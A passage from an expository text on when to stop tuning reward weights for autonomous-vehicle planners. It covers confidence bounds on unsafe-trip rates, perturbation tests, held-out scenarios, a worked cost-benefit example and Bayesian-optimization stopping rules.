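3. Halving and doubling each weight gives no better policy.
4. The result holds in scenarios that the engineer didn't use for tuning.
5. The largest gain that is still plausible is worth less than the work of finding it.

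Doing the checks in this order saves work. The first takes an hour with a calculator, and if it shows that the function rewards the car for waiting at green lights, there is no point in finding the best weights for it.

The second condition requires the upper confidence bound on the rate of unsafe trips to be below the limit, not just the measured rate. If a car has 50 unsafe trips in 5,000, its measured rate is 1.0 percent, but the 95 percent upper bound is about 1.3 percent. The car meets a limit of 1.5 percent with confidence, but more test runs would be needed to tell whether it meets a limit of 1.2 percent.

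For the third condition, the engineer fixes one weight and halves and doubles the others one at a time. This makes more sense than adding and subtracting a fixed amount, because weights can differ by factors of thousands. Stenger and colleagues searched powers of ten for the same reason, expecting a change from 1 to 10 to matter about as much as one from 10 to 100. A variant counts as better only if it dominates the current policy. Doubling the safety weight will usually make the car safer and slower, which is a different trade-off and has to be judged by how much efficiency it gives up for the added safety. If a variant dominates, the engineer adopts it and repeats the test from there.

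This test can miss improvements that need two changes at once. Suppose a planner scores 10 for ride quality. Doubling the weight on speed makes it lurch, and doubling the weight on jerk makes it sluggish, so either change alone lowers the score to 8. Doubling both could still raise it to 12. With four adjustable weights, changing one at a time gives 8 variants, and changing two at a time gives another 24, which are worth running if trials are easy to run. The test may also stop too early when the best setting is many doublings away, as in Bravo-Palacios and colleagues' study, because the first doubling may make no visible difference.

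Checking the third condition takes a long time for a learned policy. Testing the current setting and eight variants with 16 training runs each, at 22 hours per run, would take one machine 132 days. A policy that takes the weights as an input doesn't have to be retrained for each setting, though it may not respond correctly to every weight.

The fourth condition guards against weights that work only in the scenarios used for tuning. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who makes sure a reward works in the scenarios they thought of. The machine then meets a new kind of terrain, where the same reward leads to unwanted behavior. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete statement of it, and planning cautiously where the reward might differ from what the designer wants. A team that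 uses an ordinary planner can at least set aside some scenarios for testing before tuning begins, including the hardest road layouts it expects.

The new scenarios also need measures that aren't in the reward function. In a study for *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards for a simplified driving task over four rounds. The researchers counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. They used these counts like the unit tests that programmers run on new code, and deliberately kept them out of the reward features.

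Someone should also watch the car drive, because a policy can score well and still behave badly. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 learned walking and crawling policies scored above 75 percent, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

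### A worked example

In this invented example, a planner has five weights. The engineer fixes one, tunes the other four by hand, and then halves and doubles each of the four, one at a time, to get eight variants. The hand-tuned setting and the eight variants are each run on 5,000 simulated trips, and all nine have the same average trip time.

The hand-tuned setting has 50 unsafe trips, or 1.0 percent, and the best variant has 45, or 0.9 percent. The standard error of the difference is

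√(0.01 × 0.99 / 5,000 + 0.009 × 0.991 / 5,000) = 0.0019

or 0.19 percentage points. The measured difference of 0.1 points is therefore only half a standard error.

The variant's lead is even weaker evidence because the variant is the best of eight. If all eight had a true rate of 1.0 percent, the lowest count would typically be about 40 unsafe trips. The best variant has 45, so the engineer has no reason to think any variant is safer.

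Reliably telling a rate of 1.0 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 148,000 runs per setting, according to the sample-size formula in the section on testing. At 20 seconds per run, that is 34 days per setting on one machine. Many engineers would stop here and report that no variant was significantly better.

But a difference too small to detect in 5,000 runs can still matter to a large fleet. If the company provides 500,000 rides a week, 0.1 percentage points is 500 unsafe trips a week, or 26,000 a year. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 0.28 points in favor of the hand-tuned setting to 0.48 points in favor of the variant. At those limits, switching to the variant would cause 1,400 more unsafe trips a week or prevent 2,400.

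The fifth condition depends on how such a gain compares with the cost of finding it. Suppose one unsafe trip in 2,000 ends in a crash, and a crash costs $80,000, as in the earlier example. Each unsafe trip then costs $40 on average. Running both settings 148,000 times takes about 1,640 machine-hours, or $1,640 at $1 an hour.

| | Pilot project | Large service |
|---|---|---|
| Rides per week | 500 | 500,000 |
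| Unsafe trips avoided per week | 0.5 | 500 |
| Value per week | $20 | $20,000 |
| Time to repay the simulation | 82 weeks | 14 hours |

These figures assume the 0.1-point difference is real. Even if the chance of that is only one in ten, the large service still recovers the expected cost in less than a week, while the pilot project would need almost 16 years. The pilot project should therefore stop tuning and the large service should keep testing, even though both have the same weights and test results.

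The calculation leaves out engineers' time and the risk that the simulator is wrong about differences this small. Running more simulated trips won't fix errors in how the simulated drivers behave, so beyond some point the money is better spent improving the simulator.

### Automatic stopping rules

A program that searches for weights also needs a stopping rule. The simplest is to stop when the hypervolume of the policies found so far has hardly grown recently, for example by less than 1 percent over the last 50 trials.

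This rule can stop too early. If 1 percent of all settings would improve the front and the search samples at random, 50 trials in a row have a 61 percent chance of finding none of them. It takes 299 trials in a row without an improvement to be 95 percent sure that fewer than 1 percent of settings are better. The rule can also stop too late, because lucky test results enlarge the measured hypervolume even if the policies aren't improving.

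Bayesian optimization allows a better rule, because its statistical model predicts how good the untested settings could be. Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, start from the fact that the search optimizes a measured score, which differs from the true one. Suppose every setting's measured score is within ε of its true score, and the best setting found so far measures r below the best measured score available. In the worst case, the test overrates the chosen setting by ε and underrates the best one by ε, so

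true shortfall ≤ r + 2ε

If ε is 0.01, cutting r from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 0.07 to 0.03, but eliminating the remaining 0.01 lowers it only to 0.02. Makarova and colleagues therefore suggest stopping when r is about as large as the statistical error, since further searching may not noticeably improve the true score.

The exact gain left from further tuning, r, is unknown, but the model gives an upper limit on it. This limit is the most optimistic prediction for any setting minus the pessimistic estimate for the best setting tested. If these are 0.83 and 0.80, further tuning can gain at most about 0.03, provided that the model's margins of error are right.

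Later rules stop the search once the model gives at least a 1 − δ probability that the best setting found is within ε of the best possible one, where ε is now the shortfall the team will accept. *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (2024) uses such a rule and checks it by simulating from the model. With δ at 0.05, for example, a program could draw 1,000 possible versions of the scores from the model and stop if the chosen setting is within ε of the best in at least 950 of them. *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) continues this work. Other researchers have proposed rules that consider the resources further trials need, which is closer to the fifth condition.

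Makarova and colleagues' rule would stop the search in the worked example because the measured gain of 0.1 points is smaller than the standard error of 0.19. The rule is sensible for deciding whether to test more settings at 5,000 runs each, but the large service could instead test the two leading settings for longer to reduce ε.

None of these rules checks whether the score itself is sound. A search can satisfy any of them even if the reward function rewards waiting at green lights, so they can replace only part of the stopping test.

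### What reopens the search

Weights that passed the test can stop being good enough when circumstances change, most often because the car is driven on new roads. Zarrouki and colleagues note that a set of planner weights is valid only for particular operating conditions, and that performance can drop substantially when those change. Gharib and colleagues similarly note that city driving, motorways and parking call for different behavior. A team that expands from suburbs to motorways should start again at the second condition.

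A new planner or learning algorithm also needs new tuning, even if the reward function stays the same. The weak correlations that Booth and colleagues found suggest that the old weights may be no better than a fresh guess. The new planner may also reach combinations of safety and speed that the old one couldn't, in which case the old operating point is no longer on the Pareto front.

A change in the cost of a crash or the value of time can change which policy is best, even if the car stays the same. In the five-policy example from the previous section, a crash was worth 240,000 minutes of travel time, and policy R was best for any value from 67,000 to 300,000 minutes. If the cost of a crash rose by 30 percent and the value of time stayed the same, a crash would be worth 312,000 minutes and policy S would be best. If the team had kept the results for all five policies, it could work this out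 without rerunning any tests.

If the reward function is missing a term, the team has to return to the first condition. For example, if passengers complain of motion sickness and no term covers it, the engineer has to add one. The new term changes every other term's share of the total, so the old weights are at best a starting point for retuning.

The balance between the gain from more tuning and its cost can also change. The pilot project in the worked example was right to stop tuning when it ran 500 rides a week. If it grows to 500,000 with the same weights, the same undetected difference is worth a thousand times as much. Faster simulation can also make more tuning worthwhile, because it lowers the cost of each trial. Recording the fleet size and the cost per trial when tuning stops makes it easier to notice when the decision no longer holds.

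### Undominated but still the wrong trade-off

Halving and doubling the weights shows whether a nearby policy is better on every objective, but not whether the car's policy makes the right trade-off between them. For example, the policies that barely moved the truck were on the Pareto front because they used almost no energy.

Suppose an engineer tunes the weights by hand and arrives at policy Q from the previous section, which had 6 crashes per 100,000 trips and took 15 minutes per trip. No other policy dominates Q, it does equally well in new scenarios, and it meets a limit of 8 crashes per 100,000 trips. Policy R has 3 crashes per 100,000 trips and takes 17 minutes per trip. Over 100,000 trips, R adds 200,000 minutes of travel but avoids three crashes, which are worth 720,000 minutes at the official price. By that standard R is clearly better, although Q passes the first four conditions.

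Engineers can easily make this mistake when they tune weights by hand, because they judge by watching the car drive. They notice the two extra minutes on every trip, but the difference in crashes is far too small to see. If they tune until the drive feels right, they will tend to choose the faster car without deciding how much a crash should count.

Doubling and halving the safety weight, as in the third condition, usually gives one variant that is safer than the original and one that is faster. The engineer can compare the two to work out how many minutes of travel time are added for each crash avoided. Someone then has to compare that figure with the minutes per avoided crash that the company chose to accept before tuning began.
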